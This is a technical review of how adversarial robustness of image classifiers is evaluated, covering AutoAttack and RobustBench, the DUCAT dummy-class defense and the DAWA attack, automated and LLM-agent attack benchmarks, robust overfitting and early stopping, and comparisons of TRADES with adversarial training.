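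Anyone may also submit the result of a stronger or better adapted attack. The leaderboard has one column for accuracy under AutoAttack and another for the "best known" robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure from any valid attack. The two are usually nearly equal, but MeanSparse on CIFAR-100 is an exception. According to RobustBench, its accuracy is 44.78% under AutoAttack but 42.25% under Auto-PGD with BPDA. AutoAttack alone would put it first by about two points. The adapted attack puts it second, behind a model with 42.66% best known accuracy and 42.67% under AutoAttack. The leaderboard does not mark the AutoAttack result for MeanSparse as unreliable, so the automatic warning missed an error big enough to change which model came first.

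### Dummy classes

A public, unchanging test is also weak because designers know in advance what their defense will face. They may build a defense that suits the test without intending to deceive anyone. DUCAT, a defense that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024, scored much higher on AutoAttack than it deserved.

DUCAT adds a dummy class for each real class, so a CIFAR-10 model has 20 outputs instead of 10. Training teaches the model to label an ordinary picture of a frog "frog" and an adversarially altered one "dummy frog". At test time, the model reports either label as "frog". The dummy classes are meant to let the network treat clean and altered pictures differently.

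An ordinary attack tries to make some other output exceed the one for "frog". Suppose the logits are 2 for frog, 5 for dummy frog and 4 for cat. By the attack's measure it has already won, but the model still answers "frog". If it continues, it may simply raise the dummy frog's logit further, which moves the picture away from any real error. This is the same kind of inconsistent loss that spoiled the original test of Asymmetrical Adversarial Training. With $K$ real classes, and with $y+K$ as the dummy partner of class $y$, a successful attack has to satisfy

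$$\max(z_y,\,z_{y+K}) < \max_{i\notin\{y,\,y+K\}} z_i.$$

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, wrote a loss for this condition. It adds up two cross-entropy terms, one that pushes the picture away from "frog" and one that pushes it away from "dummy frog". The weight on the first term is

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{-c\,(z_y-z_{y+K})}},$$

and the weight on the second is $1-\alpha$. The attack therefore concentrates on whichever of the two outputs is currently higher, and the constant $c$ sets how sharply it switches between them. To avoid vanishing gradients, the loss also divides all logits by the gap between the two largest.

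Yu and colleagues tested DUCAT combined with three forms of adversarial training, at an epsilon of 8/255. The last column gives the result of a longer, 1,000-step attack that also tries specific target classes.

| Data and training method | AutoAttack | DAWA, 100 steps | DAWA, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 58.61% | 32.01% | 29.52% |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 50.18% | 40.65% | 39.83% |
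| CIFAR-10, Consistency | 57.18% | 34.04% | 31.32% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 25.20% | 16.56% | 10.55% |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 27.44% | 20.92% | 17.33% |
| CIFAR-100, Consistency | 25.66% | 19.16% | 14.21% |

On the model in the first row, DAWA needed only three steps to beat the whole of AutoAttack, so its success did not come from extra computation. An attack with Carlini and Wagner's loss left the same model with 73.03% accuracy, more than ordinary PGD did, probably because raising the dummy logit is the quickest way to satisfy that loss.

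DUCAT has usable gradients, no randomness and no optimization loop, so RobustBench's admission rules would not exclude it. An expert who read the paper would have seen what to attack. AutoAttack cannot account for the rule that turns the model's 20 outputs into an answer unless an evaluator builds it into the test.

### Larger and better ensembles

One response to these failures is to choose the set of attacks more carefully. Composite Adversarial Attacks, a 2021 method by Mao and colleagues, searches automatically for the most effective sequence of attacks. It improved on AutoAttack by up to one point against defenses based on adversarial training.

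Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, also object to testing at a single epsilon, because one model may be more robust than another at 8/255 and less robust at 12/255. They therefore use minimum-norm attacks, which, like FAB, search for the smallest successful change to each picture. Suppose one run finds smallest changes of 3, 6, 10 and 12 pixel levels for four pictures. That run gives a robust accuracy of 75% at an epsilon of 4/255, 50% at 8/255 and 25% at 11/255. When Scionis and colleagues varied epsilon under the l-2 norm, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the ranking.

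To build an ensemble, they start with no attacks and repeatedly give more computation to whichever attack improves the ensemble most per query. Each forward or backward pass through the model counts as one query. They chose the ensembles on 17 models and tested them on 13 others. A score of 100 means an ensemble found changes as small as those from running every attack in their collection at full length.

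With 12,000 queries per picture, the new ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models under the l-1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes), on 12 under l-2 and on 10 under l-infinity. The margins were small, and under l-infinity they were less than one point on all 13 models. The scoring may also favor the new ensembles, since they come from the same collection that defines a score of 100. AutoAttack does not report minimum changes, so Scionis and colleagues had to estimate its curve from ten values of epsilon.

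All 30 models in the study were adversarially trained. The results show that AutoAttack is already close to the best available attacks on such models, and that a user can now choose how much computation to use to get closer. The results don't apply to defenses like DUCAT, where the attacks optimize the wrong objective.

### Searching for an adaptive attack

Tramèr and colleagues concluded from their thirteen cases that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need careful tuning to the defense. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) tested this within a year in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*. They noticed that experts mostly recombine known techniques, and wrote a program that searches the combinations.

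The program first looks for a version of the model that is easier to attack. It tries removing each layer whose input and output have the same size, which would eliminate some defensive layers. It also tries BPDA at each possible place, using either an identity function or a small trained network as the approximation.

Next the program chooses among eight attack algorithms, including FGSM, PGD, Auto-PGD, FAB and Square Attack, along with their settings and a range of losses. The losses include logit matching, which had broken The Odds are Odd. The program tries 64 combinations on 100 pictures, keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of pictures and repeats until one combination is left. It then looks for a second attack that works on the pictures the first failed to break, and then a third.

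Yao and colleagues tested the program on 24 defenses and compared it with AutoAttack, to which they added BPDA so that it could run on every defense. On ten defenses, the program found between 3.0 and 50.8 percentage points more adversarial examples. On the other 14, its attacks were about as strong as AutoAttack and typically twice as fast. On five leading RobustBench models, all trained with some form of adversarial training, the program lowered accuracy by at most a further 0.08 points.

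Three of the defenses also have a tailored attack for comparison. The defense in the third row is a detector by Stutz and colleagues that rejects images on which the model has low confidence.

| Defense | AutoAttack | Automatic search | Hand-made attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, adversarially trained | 5.40% | 2.31% | 0.16% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | 6.25% | 3.07% | 0% |
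| Stutz (2020) | 77.64% | 26.87% | 31.6% |

(AutoAttack's result for k-Winners-Take-All is lower here than the 18.50% that Croce and Hein measured, presumably because the trained networks differed.)

For the first defense, Yao and colleagues removed the method behind the successful hand-made attack from the search, and the program found another that worked almost as well. Against Turning a Weakness into a Strength, it chose a fairly weak form of PGD, which doesn't produce the unusually confident predictions that the detector looks for. On the third defense, the program beat the attack that the designers had tailored to their own detector, but only with a sequence of eight attacks. With the usual three, it left 39.54%.

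The search can also stop too soon and make a model look more robust than it is. Against an adversarially trained k-Winners-Take-All model at an epsilon of 4/255, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 64.91% and the program reduced it to 63.56%. When Yao and colleagues allowed each attack 30 seconds per picture, accuracy fell to 17.70%, but the search alone took more than 25 hours.

Yao and colleagues claim to have automated the tedious trial and error, but they leave inventing new kinds of attack to people. Their program cannot read a paper or detect that a defense uses its outputs in an unusual way. It will not find a suitable loss for a model with dummy classes unless the search space already contains one.

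### AI agents as attackers

Language models can read papers and write code, so they might be able to do the part of the work that Yao and colleagues left to people. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that measures this. The model receives a defense's code, a working way to run it, 1,000 pictures and, optionally, the paper. It has to return versions of the pictures altered within the usual limits. An attack counts as successful if it lowers the defense's accuracy to less than half of its clean accuracy.

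The benchmark has two parts. One contains 24 defenses from an online course on evaluating robustness, rewritten to be short and easy to analyze. The other contains 51 implementations of defenses from 46 research papers, with the code as researchers released it. Carlini and colleagues narrowed more than 600,000 papers down to 211 suitable defenses with public code, but could run the code for only a minority of them.

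General-purpose coding agents did not break any of the defenses. The team then built an agent that works in four stages, as a human attacker might. It gets the defense running, makes it differentiable, tries FGSM and finally runs an iterative attack. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real code at the time, the agent got 31 of the 51 research defenses running in the required form and made 22 of them differentiable. FGSM worked on 13, and the iterative attack succeeded on 11.

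Many failures happened before the agent began testing robustness. It could not rewrite complicated image processing in a suitable form, or it called functions that did not exist in old software. None of the models broke any of the 16 defenses written in the first version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library. The agent also made mistakes that human evaluators make. When a gradient existed but pointed in a useless direction, the agent never found the right fix. In one case it supplied its own gradient, which was just the sum of the pixels.

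By the time of the published version, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), newer models had raised the success rates.

| Attacker | Textbook defenses broken | Research defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two Claude models did almost equally well on the textbook exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the research defenses as the other model. Testing only on the textbook exercises would have missed most of the improvement from one model to the other.

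The research score can be misleading in both directions. Some of the defenses already had published attacks that a model might have seen in training, though giving the agent the attack paper did not help it much. A perfect score may also be impossible, because the benchmark includes some adversarially trained models, and the best models of that kind keep well over half of their clean accuracy under every known attack. Carlini and colleagues also warn that a successful attack does not always refute the original paper, since they may have used a simplified version of the defense or poor settings.

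The attacks cost about $0.50 to $4 per defense in the first round of tests, so a defense designer could afford to run such an agent as well as AutoAttack before publishing. If the agent fails to break the defense, the designer should read the record of its attempts, which may show that it never got the code to run.

These results are from 2025, when models were much weaker than they are now. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents working without human help devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The 2020 claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated is no longer true in general, although the 2025 agents still failed on most of the real code for image defenses.

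## How many later methods did early-stopped adversarial training match?

Rice and colleagues tested the baseline that new defenses are compared with, whereas tailored and automatic attacks test the defenses themselves. They reran adversarial training on several datasets, measured robust error throughout, and found that the network was usually most robust well before the end of training. A network saved at that point did as well as one trained with TRADES, a 2019 variant of adversarial training that had seemed almost ten points better.

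### Robust overfitting

A network trains for many epochs, each one pass through the training pictures. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. A common schedule keeps it high for a long time and then cuts it sharply. To replicate the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues, Rice and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet, a common type of image network, for 200 epochs and divided the learning rate by ten at epochs 100 and 150. For the training attack, they used ten steps of PGD with an epsilon of 8/255.

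Robust error on the test images fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose, averaging 51.4% over the last five epochs. Robust error on the training images kept falling throughout. Rice and colleagues called this robust overfitting.

In ordinary training, large networks can fit every training picture without getting worse on new ones, so the usual practice is to train for as long as possible. The last checkpoint, or saved copy of the weights, tends to be about as good as any other, which gives researchers little reason to check whether an earlier one is better.

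The code repository *robust overfitting* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) includes training logs that show the effect at each epoch. In the run below, a smaller network, a pre-activation ResNet18, trained for 110 epochs, with one cut in the learning rate after 60.

| Point in training | Robust accuracy, training pictures | Robust accuracy, test pictures | Clean accuracy, test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
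| Last epoch before the cut | 46.02% | 47.24% | 73.44% |
| First epoch after it | 52.30% | 51.72% | 79.80% |
| Fifth epoch after it | 56.32% | 52.63% | 81.11% |
| 21st epoch after it | 60.08% | 50.53% | 82.63% |
| 50th and last | 63.87% | 48.09% | 83.28% |

The fifth epoch after the cut was the best of the run. In the last epoch, clean accuracy was at its highest and robust accuracy was at its lowest since the cut. Someone who chose a network by clean accuracy alone would have kept the one from the last epoch instead of the fifth.

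Rice and colleagues found that robust error rose on all four datasets they tried, including SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They trained pre-activation ResNet-18s, except for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 under the l-infinity limit and ResNet-50s on ImageNet.

| Data | Limit | Best robust error | Final robust error | Clean error, best checkpoint | Clean error, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
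| SVHN | l-infinity 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| SVHN | l-2 128/255 | 25.2% | 26.4% | 7.2% | 7.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | l-2 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% | 11.3% | 11.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | l-infinity 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | l-2 128/255 | 56.8% | 62.5% | 37.5% | 39.9% |
| ImageNet | l-infinity 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |
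| ImageNet | l-2 | 63.0% | 94.8% | 40.1% | 63.2% |

(The paper gives the ImageNet l-2 limit as 76/255, 128/255 and 3 in different places. The name of the log folder suggests that 3 is right.)

The rise on ImageNet is by far the largest but also the hardest to interpret. Rice and colleagues downloaded networks that were already trained and continued training them at a low learning rate. Clean error also got much worse, and the final l-infinity figure varied by almost nine points between epochs. Those runs may have had a more general problem than robust overfitting. The CIFAR-10 and SVHN results are easier to interpret because the networks lost robustness while their clean error improved slightly.

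Robust overfitting also occurs when networks are trained with the one-step FGSM attack instead of PGD. On CIFAR-10, the robust error of FGSM-trained networks rose from 53.7% at its lowest to 59.8% at the end of training. Mądry and colleagues saw a different failure in FGSM-trained networks, which were vulnerable to PGD. Running PGD on a batch of training pictures reveals that failure, but robust overfitting can't be seen on training pictures because the network keeps getting better at resisting attacks on them.

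Overfitting usually starts when the learning rate is cut, but it also occurred with all four gentler schedules that Rice and colleagues tried, including one that lowered the rate in small steps over 500 epochs. None of the four had a best checkpoint as good as that of the schedule with sudden cuts. Tuning the sudden cut helped a little. Lowering the rate from 0.1 to 0.006 instead of 0.01 improved the smaller network's best robust error from 46.7% to 46.0%.

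A learning-rate schedule can also stop training early unintentionally. FGSM training with a learning rate that rose and fell once over 50 epochs ended at 53.22%, about as good as the best checkpoint of the 200-epoch run. With more epochs, the same schedule overfitted. So if two papers both report their final network, one network may be far past its best point and the other close to it.

### What TRADES does differently

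Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from the fact that a model can fail on a picture under attack for two reasons. Either it already misclassifies the unaltered picture, or it classifies that picture correctly but some allowed change crosses a decision boundary. Robust error is the sum of the two:

$$R_{\mathrm{rob}} = R_{\mathrm{nat}} + R_{\mathrm{bdy}}.$$

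$R_{\mathrm{nat}}$ is the error on clean pictures, and $R_{\mathrm{bdy}}$ is the share of all pictures that are classified correctly but lie within epsilon of a decision boundary.

A small example shows how accuracy on clean inputs can conflict with robustness. Suppose the inputs are points on a line from 0 to 1, and the correct class switches every ε along the line. A classifier that makes no errors on clean inputs has 100% robust error, because every point is within ε of a stretch that belongs to the other class, and an attacker can move it there. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong on half the inputs, with or without an attack, so its robust error is only 50%.

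TRADES gives each kind of error its own term in the training objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big) + \beta\,\max_{\delta\in S} L\big(f_\theta(x),\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\right].$$

$f_\theta(x)$ is the list of class probabilities that the network gives for picture $x$, $L$ is the cross-entropy loss, and $\beta$ (written as $1/\lambda$ in the paper) sets the balance between the terms. The left term is the ordinary training loss on clean pictures. The right term penalizes the furthest that any allowed change to the picture can move the network's output from its output on the clean picture.

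Adversarial training has only one term, which compares the network's output on the altered picture with the correct label. The corresponding term in TRADES compares that output with the network's output on the unaltered picture, so it can also use unlabeled pictures. By itself, this term would reward a network that confidently answers "frog" to every picture, but the left-hand term prevents that.

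The attack inside TRADES is PGD, except that it changes each picture by a tiny random amount before the first step. Without this, the model's outputs for the original and altered pictures would start out identical, so the gradient would be zero and PGD would never change the picture.

On CIFAR-10, raising β in TRADES from 1 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 88.64% to 84.92% and raised robust accuracy from 49.14% to 56.61%. The adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 47.04% under the same attack, 20 steps of PGD with an epsilon of 0.031. TRADES won the robust-model track of a competition at NeurIPS 2018, with about 2,000 submissions. By 2020 researchers generally regarded it as a substantial improvement on adversarial training.

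### An early-stopped method against one that ran to the end

The published accuracies under attack correspond to errors of 43.4% for TRADES and 53.0% for adversarial training. Rice and colleagues ran the attack Zhang and colleagues had used on the best checkpoint of their own adversarially trained network and measured an error of 42.3%. With their own, slightly stronger version of PGD, they measured 43.2% for adversarial training and 45.0% for TRADES.

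They describe both networks as Wide ResNets of depth 28 and width factor 10, but Zhang and colleagues give the depth of theirs as 34. If the extra layers made any difference, they probably helped TRADES.

The original comparison was uneven because Zhang and colleagues compared a network near its most robust point with one that had probably passed its own long before it stopped training. The TRADES paper describes a run of 100 epochs with cuts in the learning rate at epochs 75 and 90, but the released code stops after epoch 76, one epoch after the first cut. When Rice and colleagues repeated the 100-epoch run, that checkpoint was the most robust of all. Mądry and colleagues trained for 200 epochs with cuts at 100 and 150 and no early stopping, according to *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020).

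Rice and colleagues then ran TRADES on the longer schedule. Its robust error was 44.1% at the best checkpoint and 50.6% at the end, compared with 43.2% and 51.4% for adversarial training. Adversarial training was therefore 0.9 points better with early stopping and 0.8 points worse without it. Both differences are much smaller than the published 9.6 points.

Early stopping may not explain all of those 9.6 points. Even without it, the rerun of adversarial training ended with a lower error than the original model (51.4% versus 53.0%), despite being tested with a stronger attack. One possible reason is a different weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

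A rerun can also easily be unfair to the later method, as one result in the appendix shows. Under an l-2 limit, TRADES had a robust error of 53.6% at best, compared with 28.4% for adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues had published no settings for that case, so Rice and colleagues used the attack settings that had worked for adversarial training. The 25-point gap is probably due more to those settings than to TRADES.

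### Choosing the checkpoint on held-out pictures

Rice and colleagues got the 42.3% and 43.2% figures by choosing the checkpoint by its robust error on the test images, then reporting its error on those same images. They acknowledge this flaw and tested how much it matters. They set aside 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images, trained a pre-activation ResNet18 on the rest, and kept the checkpoint that did best on the 1,000. Its robust error on the test images was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint chosen on the test images.

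Choosing a checkpoint by its test error is a flaw because it favors checkpoints that scored well by luck. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so a measured robust error near 47% has a standard error of about half a point. If 100 checkpoints were equally good and their measured errors varied independently, the luckiest would look about 1.25 points better than it was. Checkpoints from a single run make many of the same mistakes, so the actual bias is smaller, and the experiment with held-out images suggests that here it was at most a few tenths of a point.

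Choosing checkpoints or settings on the test data is a flaw even when the effect is that small. Nobody can tell that the effect is small without holding out some images, and those images can then be used to make the choice instead. The bias also grows with the number of checkpoints and settings a team tries, so it favors the method its designers worked on hardest, which is normally the new method rather than the baseline.

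Held-out images work well for choosing a checkpoint because robust overfitting is large. Robust accuracy measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.6 points, which is too large to separate two neighboring checkpoints but small enough to avoid one that is five or eight points worse.

### Other remedies

Early stopping discards the later part of training, so preventing the overfitting would be more satisfying. Rice and colleagues tried five standard ways to prevent overfitting in the smaller network, and tuned each one.

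An l-1 penalty adds the sum of the weights' absolute values to the loss, and an l-2 penalty adds the sum of their squares. Both push the network toward smaller weights. Cutout blanks out a random square of each training picture. Mixup trains on blends of two pictures and their labels. The last remedy adds 500,000 unlabeled pictures from a collection called TinyImages. An ordinary classifier labels them before adversarial training begins.

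| Remedy | Robust error at the end | Robust error at the best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out pictures | 46.9% | 46.7% |
| l-1 penalty | 53.0% | 48.6% |
| l-2 penalty | 55.2% | 46.4% |
| Cutout | 48.8% | 46.7% |
| Mixup | 49.1% | 46.3% |
| Unlabeled pictures | 47.1% | 40.2% |

(For early stopping, the middle column gives the error of the chosen checkpoint. The final error for the l-2 penalty is 55.2% in one table of the paper and 51.4% in another, and either is worse than early stopping.)

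None of the remedies beat early stopping when training ran to the end. Strong penalties prevented overfitting only by making the network do equally badly on training and test pictures. With weaker penalties, the network overfit again. Adding mixup or an l-2 penalty to early stopping improved the result by 0.3 or 0.4 points, which is within the sampling error.

Training with unlabeled pictures was the exception, with 40.2% robust error at the best checkpoint. Robust error in that run fluctuated over a range of almost ten points rather than rising steadily, even after training had leveled off. Those fluctuations are far too large to come from the choice of test pictures, so some checkpoints really were much better than others, and researchers still had to pick one. The gain also came from ten times as many pictures and twice as much computation per epoch, so counting it as a better way of using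 the same data would be misleading. Later researchers found other ways to reduce robust overfitting, such as the smoothing methods that Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*.

### Why double descent does not explain it

Robust overfitting looks like textbook overfitting, where a model too complex for its data memorizes it. Deep learning had seemed to be an exception because of double descent. As a network gets larger, its test error falls, rises, then falls again once the network is well beyond the size needed to fit the training data. Longer training also increases a network's effective complexity. If this had the same effect as increasing its size, a large enough network should get past the range where test error rises, and training it longer should not make it worse.

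Rice and colleagues tested this with Wide ResNets of different widths. They found double descent, with final robust error falling, rising and falling again as the networks got wider. The second fall started at a width factor of about 5. But at every width the final network was clearly worse than the best checkpoint. At a width factor of 10, robust error was 43.2% at the best checkpoint and 51.4% at the end of training. At 20, the largest their hardware could handle, the errors were 41.8% and 48.8%.

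Doubling the width improved both figures but reduced the gap between them only from 8.2 to 7.0 points. Larger networks help, but they do not cancel the harm from longer training. These results give no reason to expect that further widening would soon close the gap, though a network far wider than 20 might behave differently.

### The AutoAttack ranking

Rice and colleagues measured all of these errors with PGD on their own networks. Croce and Hein checked the released models independently with AutoAttack. Their table includes three models that used data beyond CIFAR-10. Carmon's and Alayrac's teams used unlabeled images, and Hendrycks's team trained its network on another dataset first. The table also includes Qin's model, which ranked just below TRADES, and four of the lower-ranked models, by Pang, by Ding, by Zhang and Xu, and by Kim and Wang.

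| Model | Clean accuracy | Published robust accuracy | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon (2019), extra data | 89.69% | 62.5% | 59.53% |
| Alayrac (2019), extra data | 86.46% | 56.30% | 56.03% |
| Hendrycks (2019), extra data | 87.11% | 57.4% | 54.92% |
| Early-stopped adversarial training | 85.34% | 58% | 53.42% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 56.43% | 53.08% |
| Qin (2019) | 86.28% | 52.81% | 52.84% |
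| Mądry, original model | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| Pang (2020) | 80.89% | 55.0% | 43.48% |
| Ding (2020) | 84.36% | 47.18% | 41.44% |
| Zhang and Xu (2020) | 90.25% | 68.7% | 36.45% |
| Kim and Wang (2020) | 91.51% | 57.23% | 34.22% |

Croce and Hein tested 25 models on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and early-stopped adversarial training ranked first among those trained without extra data. Fifteen of the 25 scored below the original model of Mądry and colleagues, although nearly all of the 15 were newer. A few of these, such as the ones by Wong and by Shafahi, came from attempts to make adversarial training faster, and their designers had accepted somewhat lower robust accuracy in exchange. Most of the others came from papers that claimed greater robustness.

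The lead over TRADES is only 0.34 points, or 34 pictures out of 10,000. Croce and Hein tested TRADES at its own epsilon of 0.031, about 1% smaller than 8/255, which makes the test very slightly easier. Network size probably mattered more. Rice and colleagues released two Wide ResNets, with width factors of 10 and 20. The ranked model is probably the wider one, because its clean accuracy of 85.34% does not match the 86.1% they report for the narrower one. TRADES used a width factor of 10. In Rice and colleagues' tests, doubling the width improved adversarial training by 1.4 points, about four times its lead over TRADES in the ranking. With networks of the same size, TRADES might well have come out slightly ahead.

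The early-stopped models did worse under AutoAttack in other settings. On CIFAR-100, the published robust accuracy of 28.1% fell to 18.95%, so the 71.9% error in the earlier table should be about 81%. On CIFAR-10 under an l-2 limit of 0.5, the early-stopped model came third of five with 67.68%, behind Augustin's model at 72.91% and Engstrom's at 69.24%. The early-stopped model was a small ResNet18, so this doesn't prove that the other two used better methods.

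### How much "virtually all" covers

Rice and colleagues claim that early stopping can match "virtually all" recent improvements on adversarial training. They cite four works for those improvements but reran the method from only one, TRADES.

ME-Net, another of the four, turned out to be less robust than adversarial training alone, so there was no gain to match. For logit pairing, which trains a network to give similar logits to related pictures, Rice and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Mosbach and colleagues, *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. As its title suggests, the paper is a warning about the method. Rice and colleagues present no comparison with the remaining method, feature denoising, which filters the network's internal features, so it is unclear whether early stopping matches it.

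The AutoAttack ranking supports the claim better than the paper's own experiments do. It covers far more methods, and none of those without extra data did better than early-stopped adversarial training on CIFAR-10 under the usual l-infinity limit. "Virtually all" is a fair description for that one benchmark as it stood in 2020.

The ranking does not support the stronger claim in a repository heading, "No algorithmic improvements over PGD-based adversarial training". Of the 21 methods whose training settings Pang and colleagues list, only TRADES and the rerun by Rice and colleagues stopped training early, so most of the other models in the ranking may also have been trained past their best. Zhang and colleagues had compared an early-stopped TRADES with a baseline trained to the end. The ranking often does the reverse, comparing an early-stopped baseline with methods that were not stopped early.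 A method that scored 47% after too many epochs might have scored 54% with fewer. Of the four cited improvements, Rice and colleagues tested only TRADES both with and without early stopping.

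## Which gains over adversarial training survive equal tuning?

Papers on adversarial training differ in early stopping and in most of the other settings that affect training. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang and colleagues used papers and released code to list the settings behind 21 methods for CIFAR-10. Training lasted between 30 and 300 epochs, with batches of 32 to 256 images. Weight decay, the strength of the penalty on large weights, was 0.0001 for four methods, 0.0002 for nine and 0.0005 for eight. Any of these differences could make a new method look better or worse than the baseline, regardless of how good its idea is.

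### One setting at a time

Pang and colleagues trained a WRN-34-10 (a Wide ResNet of depth 34 and width factor 10) with ordinary adversarial training at an epsilon of 8/255, changing one setting at a time to measure its effect. They always kept the checkpoint that did best under ten steps of PGD, so the effects below are in addition to that of early stopping.

| Change to the standard settings | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack |
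|---|---|
| None (weight decay 0.0005) | 52.19% |
| Weight decay 0.0002 | 48.72% |
| Weight decay 0.0001 | 46.43% |
| Adam, a different rule for updating the weights | 46.52% |
| Training attack that stops soon after it succeeds | 49.44% to 50.19% |
| Learning rate that rises gradually at the start | 51.75% to 52.13% |
| Smoother activation function | 52.70% |
| Label smoothing | 52.70% to 53.00% |

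Batch size also mattered, though they measured its effect only with PGD. Increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 images lowered accuracy from 56.60% to 50.17%. Raising the learning rate in proportion reversed most of the drop.

Testing with PGD alone can hide a loss of robustness from stopping the training attack early. In one version, clean accuracy rose from 86.07% to 88.81% and accuracy under PGD barely moved, from 56.60% to 56.41%, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell by more than two points.

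Weight decay had the largest effect, but a researcher who tuned the network on unaltered images would have missed it, because clean accuracy was between 85.87% and 86.14% at all three values. Rice and colleagues also varied weight decay, but they tried nothing below 0.0005, so they never saw the damage that smaller values do.

Robust overfitting is part of the explanation. Networks with less weight decay learn faster at first and start to overfit sooner. But when Pang and colleagues cut the learning rate at epoch 40 instead of 100, just before the overfitting began, the networks with less weight decay were still less robust. Plots of the decision boundaries suggest that more weight decay keeps images farther from the nearest boundary.

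### How much of the baseline's strength came from early stopping?

Mądry and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0002, and Rice and colleagues used 0.0005. This difference helps explain why the rerun of adversarial training beat the original model even without early stopping. We can use the networks that Pang and colleagues retrained to divide the improvement roughly into parts.

| Model | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack |
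|---|---|
| Original model of Mądry and colleagues | 44.04% |
| Best checkpoint, weight decay 0.0002 | 48.72% |
| Best checkpoint, weight decay 0.0005 | 52.19% |
| The same with a network twice as wide | 53.26% |
| Released model of Rice and colleagues, also twice as wide | 53.42% |

Early stopping and any other differences between the two teams' training code account for about 4.7 of the 9.4 points. Weight decay accounts for about 3.5 and the wider network for about one. With the old weight decay, the wider network scored 49.03%, four points below the published TRADES model instead of slightly above it. The baseline that matched many later methods was therefore adversarial training with both early stopping and well-chosen weight decay.

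The same reasoning applies to the methods that the baseline beat, since most of them also used a weight decay of 0.0001 or 0.0002. Pang and colleagues warn that a benchmark of released models will underrate good ideas that came with poor settings. Only retraining can show which ideas were underrated, and Pang and colleagues retrained just three of the other methods: TRADES and two that aim to speed up adversarial training.

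### TRADES regains a small lead

TRADES had also used the lower weight decay, so it gained from the change too. These are the results for a WRN-34-10 at 8/255, with all other settings the same within each column.

| Weight decay | Adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 48.72% | 50.94% |
| 0.0005 | 52.19% | 53.83% |

At equal weight decay, TRADES leads by about two points. The lead is unlikely to be due to chance, because five runs of a nearly identical version of TRADES averaged 53.94% with a standard deviation of 0.10. On the wider network, TRADES reached 54.39%, which at the time was the best AutoAttack result for any CIFAR-10 model trained without extra data.

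Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, independently reached the same conclusion. They trained more than 150 networks, stopped every method early using images outside the test set, and attacked the networks with Auto-PGD and a strong multi-targeted attack. A WRN-28-10 with ordinary adversarial training averaged 50.80% robust accuracy over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.23, and TRADES reached 51.91%. They note that this contradicts Rice and colleagues.

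TRADES raised robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy from 84.85% to 82.74%. Adversarial training can also gain robust accuracy and lose clean accuracy if the training attack uses a larger epsilon than the test attack. With 9.6/255 in training and 8/255 in testing, it reached 51.81% robust and 83.60% clean accuracy, so changing only the training epsilon recovered nearly all of the gain from TRADES. TRADES did not benefit in the same way from a larger epsilon.

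But a different balance between clean and robust accuracy does not explain all of the gains. When Gowal and colleagues kept the TRADES objective but used the ordinary cross-entropy loss in the training attack, robust accuracy rose to 52.76%. TRADES also stayed 0.7 points ahead of the larger-epsilon version when both trained on 500,000 extra images. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, reports that a new family of losses beat Gowal and colleagues' version of TRADES on both clean and robust accuracy, over three runs in each setting. In matched comparisons, better objectives have usually added a point or two, less than the effect of a poorly chosen weight decay.

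### When TRADES overstates robustness

TRADES can also appear more robust than it is. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) repeated the same CIFAR-100 training with different random seeds, using a ResNet-18 and setting β, the weight on the stability term, to 3. Seven of ten runs showed signs of gradient masking. One of those seven scored 28.72% under ten-step PGD but 10.42% under AutoAttack. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered its accuracy to 12.15% by itself, while Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss lowered it to 19.24%. A normal run scored 24.41% under ten-step PGD and 20.27% under AutoAttack.

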